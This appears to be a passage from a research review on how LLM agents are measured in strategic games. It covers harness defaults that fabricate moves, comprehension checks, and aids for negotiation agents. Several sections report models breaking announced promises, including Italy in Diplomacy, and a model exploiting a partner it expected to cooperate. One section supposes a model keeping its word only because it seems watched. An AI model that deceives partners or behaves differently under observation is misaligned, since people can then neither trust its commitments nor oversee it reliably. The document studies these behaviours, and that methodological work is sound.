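Wongkamjan and colleagues also asked human players to mark their own messages as true or false when they sent them. Experts identified 16 lies in a sample of 1,611 messages, but the senders had marked only three of those 16 as false. In one, a player agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true and then moved into Burgundy. Some of these players probably changed their minds, and others may have mislabelled their messages. So even among people, a broken promise is weak evidence that the speaker was lying when they made it.

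### Putting the promise back

Researchers could separate forgetting from betrayal by replaying a turn in which Italy broke its promise to Austria. They would rerun the order phase, say, 30 times in each of three versions. The first would change nothing, the second would restate the promise to Italy just before it writes its orders, and the third would also supply the exact legal order that keeps the promise.

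If Italy supported Austria in 5 of the unchanged reruns and 26 of those with the promise restored, it had probably forgotten the promise. If restoring the promise made no difference but supplying the order raised the number to 26, Italy probably couldn't write the order itself. If it supported Austria about five times in every version, it was probably unwilling to keep the promise, and its private note might show why.

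A reminder of the promise can also imply disapproval of breaking it, so a model that had meant to cheat might keep its word because someone seemed to be watching. To reduce this effect, researchers could restore the promise as an ordinary line in the message log and, in one version, add that players are free to break their word. Listing only the order that keeps the promise could push the model towards it, so the prompt should also list a legal order that breaks it.

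Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, ran a similar test outside Diplomacy. They gave nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, six simple games in which each player announces a move and then privately chooses one. The prompt repeated the model's announcement when it chose its move, so the model did not have to remember it. The moves were also easy to write, such as yes or no, or a number from 0 to 5. On average, the models still departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios.

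Models therefore break announced commitments even when they have the record in front of them and can easily write the move. But the experimenters had assigned the announcements, so these were not quite the models' own promises, and the prompt told each model to maximise its payout. Many of the breaches also harmed nobody. In one game, each player gains a dollar by not volunteering, as long as someone else volunteers. If two players have said they will volunteer, one of them can back out at no cost to the group.

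Shi and colleagues sorted the breaches by who gained and who lost. Models broke their promises 73 per cent of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, and 38 per cent of the time when their gain would hurt it. When a breach could leave neither the model nor the group better off, models still broke their promises 19 per cent of the time, and some of these breaches look like blunders. In the fishing game, for example, the lake collapses if three players take more than nine fish between them. If all three announce a catch of three and one takes four, everyone gets nothing. Shi and colleagues attribute such cases to apparent errors in reasoning about the limit, although a few may have been gambles that another player would take less.

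They also had GPT-5.1 read the models' explanations for 20,428 breaches, and most of the explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. They conclude that the models mostly pursued payoffs without reflecting on their announcements, and seldom deceived deliberately. The explanations are weak evidence for this, because the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", and a model can take a promise into account without mentioning it. Replaying Diplomacy turns would add evidence from promises that the models had made themselves and from private notes written before the breach.

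## How often does the software, and not the model, make the hostile move?

The software that runs the game, called the harness, has supplied anywhere from none to most of a model's moves. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player always scores higher by defecting, but both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* describes a repeated version in which the harness filled in 78 per cent of Kimi K2 Thinking's moves, always with defection. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made 40,000 choices between cooperating and defecting, and the harness never had to supply one.

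### From answer to move

When a model chooses to cooperate, its choice goes through several steps before it counts as a move, and it can go wrong at any of them.

The prompt needs to tell the model both the rules and what form its answer should take. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), for example, tells the model to think step by step and then write a line with "ACTION:" and one word. If the prompt leaves out something the model needs, the model may never produce a usable move. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested models on Chinese chess under two settings. In the setting where the harness restricted what the models could observe, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 forfeited 310 and 313 of their 357 trials, respectively, before playing a move. Across all models, invalid or missing actions ended 28 per cent of the failed trials in that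 setting and at most 6 per cent in the other.

Harnesses usually limit the length of an answer or the time it can take. A model that reasons at length may reach the limit before it answers, and the harness then receives half a sentence or nothing.

The harness extracts a move by searching the model's text, and it may pick up the wrong part, as when "4 loads of 10" became 4 in one version of the farming example. In an auction in the *Auditing* experiments, when the harness could not read an answer in the expected format, a backup rule looked for any bare number. This rule replaced between 1 and 11 per cent of the bids of three models that had given good answers.

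A move that the harness can read may still fail the legality check. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), 38 per cent of mistakes were illegal chess moves, and the other 62 per cent were answers that the harness could not interpret as an action.

When a model's reply is unusable, many harnesses prompt it again, once or several times. If that fails too, they enter a default action, end the game or skip the turn.

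### What the default does to the result

If the harness cannot use a share *q* of a player's answers, and the player cooperates in a share *c* of the rest, the recorded cooperation rate is

(1 − *q*)*c* + *qd*,

where *d* is 1 if the default is cooperation and 0 if it is defection. For a player who always cooperates and gives 5 per cent unreadable answers, this comes to 100 per cent with one default and 95 with the other, which seems a small difference.

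It is larger over a whole match. The chance that all 20 answers in a 20-round game are readable is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, so the player has a 64 per cent chance of at least one recorded defection. If both players are like this, 87 per cent of matches will contain a defection that nobody chose, and a partner may retaliate against it. (This assumes that failures are independent. If they bunch together in a few matches, fewer matches are affected, but those are affected more.)

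The same unreadable answer can look like almost anything:

| Game | Default | What the player seems to have done |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Exploited its partner |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Trusted its partner |
| Paying into a common pool | 0 | Left the others to pay |
| Fishing in a common lake | 0 | Held back for the others |
| Negotiation | Reject or forfeit | Walked out |
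| Diplomacy | Hold | Broke a promise of support, or kept one of neutrality |

Researchers disagree about which move to record by default when a model's answer is unreadable. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, record a defection if the answer is still unreadable after one retry, and call this choice "conservative". It is conservative for a claim that models cooperate, because it can only count against that claim, but it helps support a claim that models are selfish. *Payoff scaling* also records a defection, but argues more carefully that this default lowers measured cooperation and so cannot have produced the cooperation the paper reports.

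The size of an effect can also show whether the harness's default move could explain it. Ye and colleagues found that changing only the layout of a model's instructions, from prose to a list or table, shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. If unreadable answers alone caused this, the harness must have filled in at least 76 per cent of the moves under one of the layouts. That seems unlikely for such a capable model, although fewer filled-in moves would be enough if the players reacted to the false defections.

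The organisers of a 2025 competition made the opposite choice. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes how 76 teams entered 944 agents in four games, each with its own rule for unusable answers. These are the figures for the final stage:

| Game | Effect of an unusable answer | Games with a recorded error |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, three players | Becomes cooperation | 0% |
| Colonel Blotto (dividing troops among battlefields) | Two in a row lose the game | 8.5% |
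| Codenames (giving clues to hidden words) | An illegal clue ends the game | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia (finding players with hidden roles) | Two in a row when voting eliminate the player | 50.3% |

The organisers acknowledge that the zero in the first row is partly an artefact of the rule. One small model lost 77 of its 79 games of Colonel Blotto because it gave invalid answers, yet it has no recorded errors in 152 games of the prisoner's dilemma. It may have done better there because choosing between two words is easier than dividing troops, but the harness would also have recorded any nonsense answer as cooperation.

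### Freight prices and forfeits

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, November 2026) tested nine open models, released in 2024 and early 2025, in bargaining over freight prices against fixed programs. Each model spent 40 simulated days as a carrier selling transport and 40 as a shipper buying it. It had to fill in a form with an action (offer, accept or reject) and an amount. It had 90 seconds for each attempt and forfeited after two failed retries.

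| Model | First answer usable, as carrier | First answer usable, as shipper | Days with a deal, as carrier | Days with a deal, as shipper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32% | 26% | 38% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 58% | 80% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 49% | 52% | 90% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55% | 81% | 100% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55% | 88% | 97% | 100% |
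| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 98% | 82% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 25% | 26% | 3% | 3% |

(The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.)

A model's compliance can depend on its role and the hardware it runs on. Llama 3.3 70B gave a usable first answer 98 per cent of the time when buying and 68 per cent when selling. DeepSeek-R1 70B took 92 seconds per call on average, just over the limit, because it did not fit into the memory of the researchers' graphics card. On a better computer, it might have closed many more deals.

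In one case, the harness ended a negotiation because a model formatted its acceptance incorrectly. DeepSeek-R1 7B, playing a shipper, answered "accept" with the amount $3,022.19, but the form required the amount to be empty for anything except an offer. The harness asked again, and the model gave the same answer twice more and forfeited, which its partner saw as the shipper walking away. The model may have been confused about more than the form, though, since two turns earlier the harness had rejected a correctly written acceptance because no open offer was within the model's own limits.

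Forfeits also made some weak models look like good negotiators. A day without a deal scored zero, while a carrier that agreed to a bad price lost money. As carriers, the three smallest models lost $49 a day on average and the three middle-sized ones lost $113, partly because the smallest failed to make a deal more often. DeepSeek-R1 70B made a deal on one day in 40, but did significantly better than a simple rule-based program that always made a deal and lost $61 a day.

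### Newer models in Age of LLM

Models from 2026 also give unusable answers, but careful software can keep most of these from becoming moves. In the strategy game of *Age of LLM*, models fought 54 matches and took up to three actions a turn. If an answer was late or malformed, the harness made up to three attempts to get a usable one. If all three failed, it paused the match and later ran the turn again, never substituting a move. If an answer was readable but contained an illegal action, the harness dropped that action and kept the others.

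| Model | Matches | Illegal actions | Retries for timeouts or connection errors | Retries for malformed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 5 | 1.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 2.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 3.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 8 | 3.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 | 10 | 4.9% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 5.6% | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15 | 5.6% | 5 | 0 |
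| MiMo 2.5 Pro | 9 | 5.6% | 22 | 14 |
| MiniMax M3 | 7 | 6.1% | 22 | 6 |
| GLM 5.1 | 10 | 6.4% | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 5 | 6.4% | 1 | 0 |
| GLM 5.2 | 6 | 6.6% | 2 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 5 | 7.0% | 0 | 24 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 5 | 8.0% | 1 | 24 |
| Grok 4.3 | 4 | 8.6% | 0 | 0 |

Of the 5,258 actions, 5.6 per cent were illegal. Players needed at least one retry in 108 of roughly 2,000 turns, or about 5 per cent, so the rate used in the 64 per cent calculation is realistic for recent models without retries. With retries, only two turns ended in three failures. Writing a readable answer is also a different skill from choosing a legal action, as Grok 4.3 never needed a retry but had the highest rate of illegal actions.

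The software can still mislead an opponent by dropping an action. Under the rules, a diplomatic proposal made too early in the match never reaches the other side, so an agent that tried to make peace at that point would look to its opponent as though it had not tried.

### Corrections that changed the findings

The *Auditing* experiments cover 1,855 games between seven models. The researchers published a correction after comparing the recorded moves with the models' original answers. The experiments limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), including any hidden reasoning. Kimi K2 Thinking often reached this limit before answering and returned nothing, which is why the harness defected for it so often in the prisoner's dilemma.

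The software caused most of the apparent breakdown in cooperation. In the original records, cooperation across all the models fell to 76 per cent as the games went on. Among the answers the models actually gave, it started at about 95 per cent, fell to 89 per cent and stayed there until the last round.

The same fault made the models look honest in another game, where players could bluff about a number they held. The harness entered a default claim, too low to be a bluff, for nearly all of Kimi K2's turns and 86 per cent of GPT-5-mini's. The recorded bluffing rate gradually fell to 34 per cent, which the first version presented as a sign that models were converging on the best strategy. Among the models' real answers, the rate was between 48 and 64 per cent. In the auction, the default was the bid that theory recommends, so Kimi K2 seemed to be an excellent bidder even though it mostly gave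 no answer.

Models that answered properly had played against these defaults, and the false defections also lowered their ratings in the prisoner's dilemma by 116 to 144 points, on a scale like the one used for chess players. The first version's main finding was that models that were good at bluffing were bad at judging what a partner believed, with a correlation of −0.95. Only four models had enough real answers in both games to check this, and their correlation was −0.36, with a confidence interval from −0.96 to 0.85. The researchers retracted the finding because their data could not settle it.

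They also found a mistake unrelated to unreadable answers. The log for games described in drier language lacked a field, and the analysis program counted the missing data as zero bluffs, so the first version reported that models stopped bluffing altogether in those games. With the error fixed, the drier wording made no difference to Claude Haiku 4.5's bluffing rate and raised GPT-4o-mini's from 8 per cent to at least 65.

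A large fault does not always overturn a result. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) simulated how cooperation evolves, using collections of strategies written by models. Gemini 3.1 Pro should have written 75 strategies for each collection, but its output was cut short, leaving two collections with only 21 and 7. After the missing strategies were generated, cooperative strategies came out ahead slightly more often, and the main conclusions did not change. The fault may have done less harm because it omitted strategies without adding false ones.

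### Remedies and their biases

**Restricted formats** prevent many failures. Some software enforces a format by blocking the model from writing anything that would break it. But a model that has misunderstood the game will then produce a legal move that looks deliberate. The format may also affect the choice itself. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that limits on a model's output, and the order in which it sees its options, can change its decisions.

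Giving a model a list of legal moves helps when it has forgotten the rules, although *LLM CHESS* describes models that chose illegal moves even when given the list. Supplying the list also makes it harder to tell whether the model understood the game.

Retries fixed nearly every failed turn in *Age of LLM*, but they work less well if a model repeats its mistake, as the shipper did. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) describes earlier experiments that gave small models a record of a failed request to a software tool. The record made every instruction-trained model more likely to repeat the request, mainly because the words were now in its prompt. A harness could avoid this by explaining the error without repeating the move, or by sending the original prompt again.

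Dropping the affected answers is safe only if they resemble the rest, and often they won't. Suppose an agent chooses to cooperate 60 times and defect 40 times, but writes more reasoning before it defects. A length limit cuts off 2 of the cooperative answers and 20 of the defections. Among the 78 answers that remain, the cooperation rate is 74 per cent, when it should be 60. Retrying could have a similar effect if the agent writes less reasoning the second time and so cooperates more. Dropping whole matches is worse still, because with two players, 20 rounds and 5 per cent unreadable answers, only 13 per cent of matches would remain.

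**Reporting every plausible default** avoids guessing what the missing answers were. In the same example, cooperation is 58 per cent if all 22 missing answers count as defections and 80 per cent if they all count as cooperation, so the true figure must lie in between. The width of this range equals the share of missing answers. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would be one percentage point for GPT-5-mini and 78 for Kimi K2, which is too wide to support any conclusion about Kimi K2's disposition.

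This range covers only the missing answers. If the harness entered a defection in round 3, the other player saw it, and changing the entry afterwards does not change what that player did in round 4. To find out whether the default affected the rest of the match, researchers have to rerun the games with a different default.

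## How can researchers check that agents understood the game?

Even when the harness records an agent's move correctly, the agent may have chosen it without understanding the game. Researchers can check for this by asking the agent about the rules and the state of play. Economists faced the same problem with human players, but in their games mistakes usually looked like kindness rather than hostility.

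### Kindness or confusion?

In a public-goods game, each player divides some money between a private account and a common pool. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, gave each of five players 60 tokens a round. A player earned one cent for each token they kept, and every player earned half a cent for each token put in the pool. Giving a token therefore cost the giver half a cent and earned the other four players a total of two cents. A player who cared only about their own earnings should have given nothing, but people gave 44 per cent of their tokens on average over ten rounds.

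Some of these people may have been generous, and others may not have realised that giving lost them money. Researchers cannot distinguish the two groups by the amounts alone, because nobody can give less than nothing, so the only mistake a selfish player can make is to give something.

Andreoni removed the reasons for kindness while keeping the best selfish strategy the same. He paid some players by their rank within the group, from 95 cents for the highest earner in a round to 65 cents for the lowest. The five payments always came to the same total, so giving could no longer make the group richer. He counted any giving that remained as confusion. Seeing a rank might itself change how people played, so he also showed ranks to a separate set of players but paid them normally.

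| Players | Choices in which they gave something |
|---|---|
| Normal pay, no ranks shown | 72% |
| Normal pay, ranks shown | 57% |
| Paid by rank | 26% |

Andreoni concluded that confusion explained at least a third of the choices to give and kindness at least 43 per cent. The rest, which disappeared when players saw their ranks but were not paid by them, could have been either. Confusion explained 81 per cent of the choices to give in the first round and 14 per cent in the last. Researchers using this method can mistake kindness for confusion. One player who was paid by rank gave everything away in later rounds to "give others a chance".

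In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) had some people play with three computers instead of three other people. They told these players that the computers' contributions were fixed in advance and that nobody else was in the group. People gave 28.6 per cent of their tokens when playing with computers and 52.8 per cent when playing with people. If giving to a computer is always due to confusion, and people are equally confused in both games, confusion explains 54 per cent of the giving in the game with people (28.6/52.8).

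Both assumptions may be wrong. The game with computers may have been easier to understand, which would make the estimate too low. But some players may not have wanted to look greedy to the experimenters, which would make the estimate too high.

### The same people pass one quiz and fail another

Economists still disagree about how much giving in public goods games is due to confusion. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* that people gave more to humans than to computers, and concluded that social preferences matter more than confusion. They suggest that people who give to computers may be following a social norm. Players had to pass a quiz before starting, and only 2.5 to 4 per cent of them then misunderstood the game by the researchers' measure.

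However, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74 per cent of the players in one of these experiments answered wrongly when asked whether the best contribution for one's own earnings depends on what the others give. The correct answer is no. Wang and colleagues' question asked how much a player should contribute to earn the most if the others had contributed 30 units, and the correct answer is zero. Someone who answers only this second question correctly may still believe that giving will persuade the others to give more in the same round. Wang and colleagues replied that researchers should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

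Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that people can be wrong about what is best for the group as well as what is best for themselves. They prefer a six-question test that covers both. They also report that describing the game as taking from a pool instead of giving to it changes how many people seem confused.

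Tests of language models should also cover both kinds of confusion. An agent that wants to help the group but does not know how may look selfish, as GPT-4o-mini may have in GovSim's lake scenario.

### Asking the models

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested whether Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, all now old models, understood a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The researchers asked comprehension questions in every round of three 100-round trial games. Some questions covered the rules, such as the lowest payoff a player can get in a round. Others covered the history, such as what a player did in round 5, or the current state, such as a player's total points. Accuracy was mostly between 80 and 100 per cent.

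The questions helped improve the prompt. An earlier version listed the points from each round but gave no totals, and Llama 2 often made mistakes adding them up. Its accuracy became almost perfect once the prompt included the totals.

The amount of history in the prompt also affected Llama 2's moves. Against an opponent that always defected, it began defecting too within about ten rounds. It kept defecting if the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, but if the prompt contained the whole history, it gradually returned to cooperating and by round 50 cooperated almost every time. Someone who saw only the full-history results might have called Llama 2 forgiving. Fontana and colleagues suggest that it preferred cooperation and had trouble using long prompts. They chose the ten-round version for their main experiments because it produced the defection they considered sensible, so Llama 2's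 behaviour there partly reflects their choice. The other two models cooperated at the same rate whatever the length of the history.

Later researchers have used similar checks at different times and treated failures differently.

- *Group size effects* adapted the questions to a game in which agents try to settle on the same name. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports accuracy that was nearly always above 80 per cent, among agents with randomly generated memories.
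- Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, questioned three small open models after every match of a prisoner's dilemma tournament. The model called Cogito did worst, and they kept it in the study.
- de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, gave models four quizzes before play, on the rules, anonymity, partners' reputations and how the experiment matched players. Every model scored 100 per cent.
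- Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment in a sequential social dilemma*, gave eight models a test written for human players. Most passed more than 97 per cent of the time, but three passed less than 23 per cent of the time. They kept all eight.

Tonini and Galke used Cogito's low score to explain its behaviour. It cooperated in 50 to 59 per cent of rounds, depending on the type of tournament, while the other two models cooperated in 13 to 43 per cent. It also distinguished least between teammates and rivals. They suggest that it may have been following a bias or a superficial pattern instead of a strategy. The prompt called cooperation "action_a" and listed it first, so a model that didn't understand the game and tended to pick the first option would have appeared cooperative. Swapping the labels would test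 this. With only three models, the link between low understanding and high cooperation could also be a coincidence.

In Saponara and colleagues' study, models played a game in which two players take turns choosing to stop or pass. Stopping gives 75 per cent of the money to the player who stops and the rest to the other, while passing lets the amount grow. GPT-5.4-Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B all stopped at nearly every opportunity, but GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B usually failed the comprehension test and Gemma did not. Stopping is therefore better evidence of selfishness in Gemma than in the other two.

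But a model that fails a test may still understand part of the game. GPT-5.4-Nano and GPT-5.4-Mini failed almost entirely because of one question, and Saponara and colleagues had turned off reasoning for all the models. They kept the failing models because their behaviour might still respond meaningfully to new information. When given descriptions of real people's social preferences, GPT-5.4-Mini reproduced human play in one version of the game better than any other model. That may be useful for predicting people, but it doesn't show what GPT-5.4-Mini would do if it understood the game.

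### Games with only one sensible move

de Melo and colleagues also tested understanding with a second game, in which cooperating is always better for the player who does it. They described both games as investments in a green or a blue project, where green means cooperation.

| Your choice, partner's choice | Your points in the prisoner's dilemma | Your points in the second game |
|---|---|---|
| Green, green | 5 | 8 |
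| Green, blue | 2 | 7 |
| Blue, green | 7 | 7 |
| Blue, blue | 3 | 3 |

In the second game, a harmony game, even a completely selfish player should always choose green. Yet Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, all released in 2024 or early 2025, did so only about 60 per cent of the time. They often copied what their partner had done. In one explanation, Claude 3.5 wrote that choosing blue would guarantee it at least 7 points, although it would get only 3 if its partner also chose blue. So models that score 100 per cent on quizzes can still misapply a payoff table when they play.

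Houser and Kurzban used a game with computers to remove the reasons to be kind, then measured how much giving remained. De Melo and colleagues did the reverse with the harmony game, which let them measure how much defection remained without the reasons to be selfish. The older models defected in about 40 per cent of rounds in the harmony game, and individual models defected in 43 to 57 per cent of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. If we subtract the first rate from the second, as Houser and Kurzban did with giving, confusion could explain most of the apparent hostility. This is probably an overestimate, because copying a partner who defects is a mistake in the harmony game but can be sensible in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

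Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 always cooperated in the harmony game. They defected in 43 to 48 per cent of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma, not much less often than the older models, but their cooperation in the harmony game makes confusion of this kind a much less likely explanation. Smaller open models from 2025 and 2026, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, did not always cooperate even in the harmony game.

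An agent can defect in the harmony game even when it understands the payoffs. When the researchers reduced the newer models' reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defected once. It wrote that its partner had chosen blue four times in a row and that choosing blue too might persuade the partner to change. It correctly noted that this might leave it with 3 points, so it was willing to accept a lower score to punish its partner, as people sometimes are.

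In Huynh and colleagues' game, four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk of disaster, which also looks like confusion. But the researchers hadn't told the models what their goal was, and had written in the prompt that the group "must" reach its target. Most models contributed less when told that only their own final payoff mattered. Replacing "must" and similar words with neutral ones made little difference on its own. Much of the pointless giving may therefore have been a guess about what the experimenters wanted, which is similar to Wang and colleagues' explanation of why people give to computers.

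### Knowing a rule and acting on it

A model can also answer a question correctly and then fail to act on the answer, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) demonstrates this with Gemma 2 27B, a 2024 model, in a game like choosing between slot machines. The researchers had the model calculate a score for each machine, combining its average payout with a bonus for machines it had rarely tried, and then choose the highest-scoring machine. The model's calculations identified the right machine 89 per cent of the time, but it often failed to choose it. The game had no other players, so selfishness cannot explain the gap.

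The gap between mentioning a strategy and playing it can depend on the language of the prompt. *Skill Issue* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on Nim, a game in which players take turns removing objects from piles. The model mentioned the winning strategy about equally often in English and French, but it played the best first move 80.8 per cent of the time in English and 24.6 per cent in French. It might have passed a quiz on the strategy in either language.

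Taking more notes does not always help agents play better. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) describes agents that kept long notes on strategy and still lost. In a game about trapping a cat, one agent correctly noted that it should contain the cat early, but it did not act until the cat was almost at the edge of the board.

The gap between belief and action also appears when researchers read beliefs from models' internal activations rather than from what models say. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* reports that models would have earned more in about 95 per cent of games if they had acted on those beliefs. Putting the beliefs into the prompt made models more likely to act on them, but didn't reliably raise their payoffs.

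In a shared-resource game, an agent that fails to apply what it knows would look greedy. Llama-3-70B, for instance, could calculate a sustainable catch in GovSim's skill tests but rarely chose one. Researchers cannot conclude that such an agent is selfish just because it passed the tests. They first need to check whether it uses the same knowledge when it has nothing to gain by ignoring it, such as when it manages the lake alone.

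### When to ask

Each type of check misses something different.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz before play | A misread rule | Losing track later, or not using the rule |
| Questions to a separate copy during play | Wrong totals and forgotten moves | Whether the player used the answer |
| Questions to the player itself during play | What it believed just before its move | How it would have moved without the question |
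| Disguised or altered game | A memorised answer | Whether the new story changed its aims |

A quiz can change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Andreoni's players gave 44 per cent of their tokens when they saw no ranks and 23 per cent when they saw them, although their pay was calculated the same way. Similarly, asking a fishing agent how much everyone can take without shrinking the stock might prompt it to fish less, as the extra sentence did in GovSim. Huynh and colleagues avoided this by asking their questions in separate calls, so the answers never entered the game. Researchers who want to quiz the players themselves could check for this effect by giving half the agents a quiz about the game and the other half an unrelated quiz of the same length, then comparing how the two halves play.

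Questions during play can sometimes give evidence that a choice was deliberate. Before each round, de Melo and colleagues asked models how likely their partner was to cooperate. In the last round against generous partners with good reputations and friendly expressions, GPT-5.2 put the chance at 88 per cent on average, then defected in all ten runs. It expected cooperation and took advantage of it, so fear of being exploited is an unlikely explanation.

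Disguising a game helps researchers catch models that recite a familiar answer. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a well-known puzzle about what someone believes is inside a closed container. When researchers made the container transparent, three models still gave the usual answer. Newer models may no longer make that mistake, and such tests go out of date as models improve.

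A model may still recognise a familiar game when only the names are changed. Tonini and Galke removed the words "cooperate" and "defect" but kept the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which a model could have recognised. Changing the payoffs is a stronger test because the memorised answer becomes wrong. Researchers could keep the same story and switch between the prisoner's dilemma and the harmony game without telling the model which one it is playing. A model that understands the payoffs should always cooperate in the harmony game, unless it is willing to accept a lower payoff to punish its partner. If it cooperates there, its choices in the prisoner's dilemma are better evidence of its disposition.

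## What changes when calculation, records or inference are done for the agent?

A comprehension check can show that an agent adds badly or forgets what its partner offered, but it can't show that either problem caused a negotiation to fail. Researchers can apply the counterfactual test by doing the adding or remembering for the agent, keeping its goal and partner the same, and seeing whether the negotiation still fails.

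The landlord in the earlier example left the rent out of its total and rejected a good offer. A researcher could help it in five ways.

| Help | What the landlord might receive |
|---|---|
| Calculator | This offer is worth 18 points to you |
| Ledger of agreements | In round 2 you both accepted a 30-month lease |
| Forecast | If you ask for $1,000, the tenant will probably leave |
| Correct belief about the other side | The tenant's best alternative is worth 12 points |
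| Module that chooses the move | (The program accepts the offer itself) |

With any of the first four kinds of help, the landlord still decides what to do, and can still choose to punish the tenant even when every calculation is correct. With the fifth, a program makes the decision instead. If the outcome then improves, we learn that the program bargains better than the model, but not why the model bargained badly.

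An improvement also doesn't show that the agent is kind. A selfish fishing agent has good reason to fish less once it learns that doing so will increase its own catch in the long run.

### A program that names the price

The fifth kind of help produced the largest improvement. In *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*, Xia, He and colleagues (2024) had early models bargain as buyers against GPT-3.5 over 930 products with real Amazon prices. Even GPT-4 completed only 37.55 per cent of the deals that could have benefited both sides, and its losses from paying over budget outweighed its gains.

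The researchers then had a program control the price range of the buyer's offers, while the model only wrote the sentences around them. The buyers' deal rate rose from 26.67 to 88.88 per cent, and their profits rose about tenfold. The method worked even for a model that had not been trained to follow instructions.

The program spared the buyers from comparing prices with budgets, but it also replaced their bargaining stance, including how low they started and how quickly they raised their offers. It would have helped a stubborn buyer as well as one who was bad at arithmetic, so the improvement doesn't show that the buyers had been failing at arithmetic.

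A high deal rate takes very little skill. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a program that moved 30 per cent of the way from its last price to its limit with each offer, and it completed 99.9 per cent of the possible deals. Steady concessions may therefore account for much of the improvement in Xia and colleagues' experiment. To isolate the effect of the arithmetic, Xia and colleagues could have let the model choose its opening price and its concessions, and used a program only to check each price against the budget.

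### A counterpart with no secrets from the researchers

When two language models negotiate, either one may be responsible for a missed deal. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, by having the agent under test negotiate with a program whose workings they knew completely. The agent plays a buyer or a seller, and the two sides bargain over a single price for up to ten rounds.

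The program has a hidden type with three parts: its limit, its urgency and its stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). It never agrees to a price beyond its limit. When it makes a new offer, it moves part of the way towards that limit:

new price = last price − λ(last price − limit) + noise,

where λ is between 0 and 1. If the program is selling, last asked for 80 and has a limit of 50, then with λ = 0.2 it asks for about 74. Urgency raises λ and an aggressive stance lowers it. The program also concedes less to an agent that has just conceded a lot. GPT-5.2 puts the program's moves into words but cannot change them.

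Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 negotiations, 1,200 of which had a price that suited both sides. These are some of the results:

| | Possible deals completed | Share of the gain, when it made a deal | Share of the gain, counting missed deals as zero | Negotiations with a critical violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 70% | 69% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72% | 69% | 1.3% |
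| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 61% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2% | 61% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 52% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36% | 19% | 0% |
| Program conceding 30% at a time | 99.9% | 39% | 39% | 0% |

(A critical violation is an invalid action, a price outside the permitted range or a price worse than the agent's own limit.)

All the 2026 models completed at least 95 per cent of the possible deals. GPT-4o-mini, the small model from 2024, walked away from nearly half of them and never broke its own limit, which looks like hard bargaining.

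### Inference, uncertainty and control

Because Zhang and colleagues knew how the program worked, they could calculate how well an ideal planner would do against it. They then split the gap between each agent and the planner into three parts by giving the agent more information. Let *B* be the agent's average gain without help. *P* is its gain when, in every round, it also receives the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the program's possible types. *R* is its gain when it is told the type outright, and *O* is the planner's gain. Then

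*O* − *B* = (*P* − *B*) + (*R* − *P*) + (*O* − *R*).

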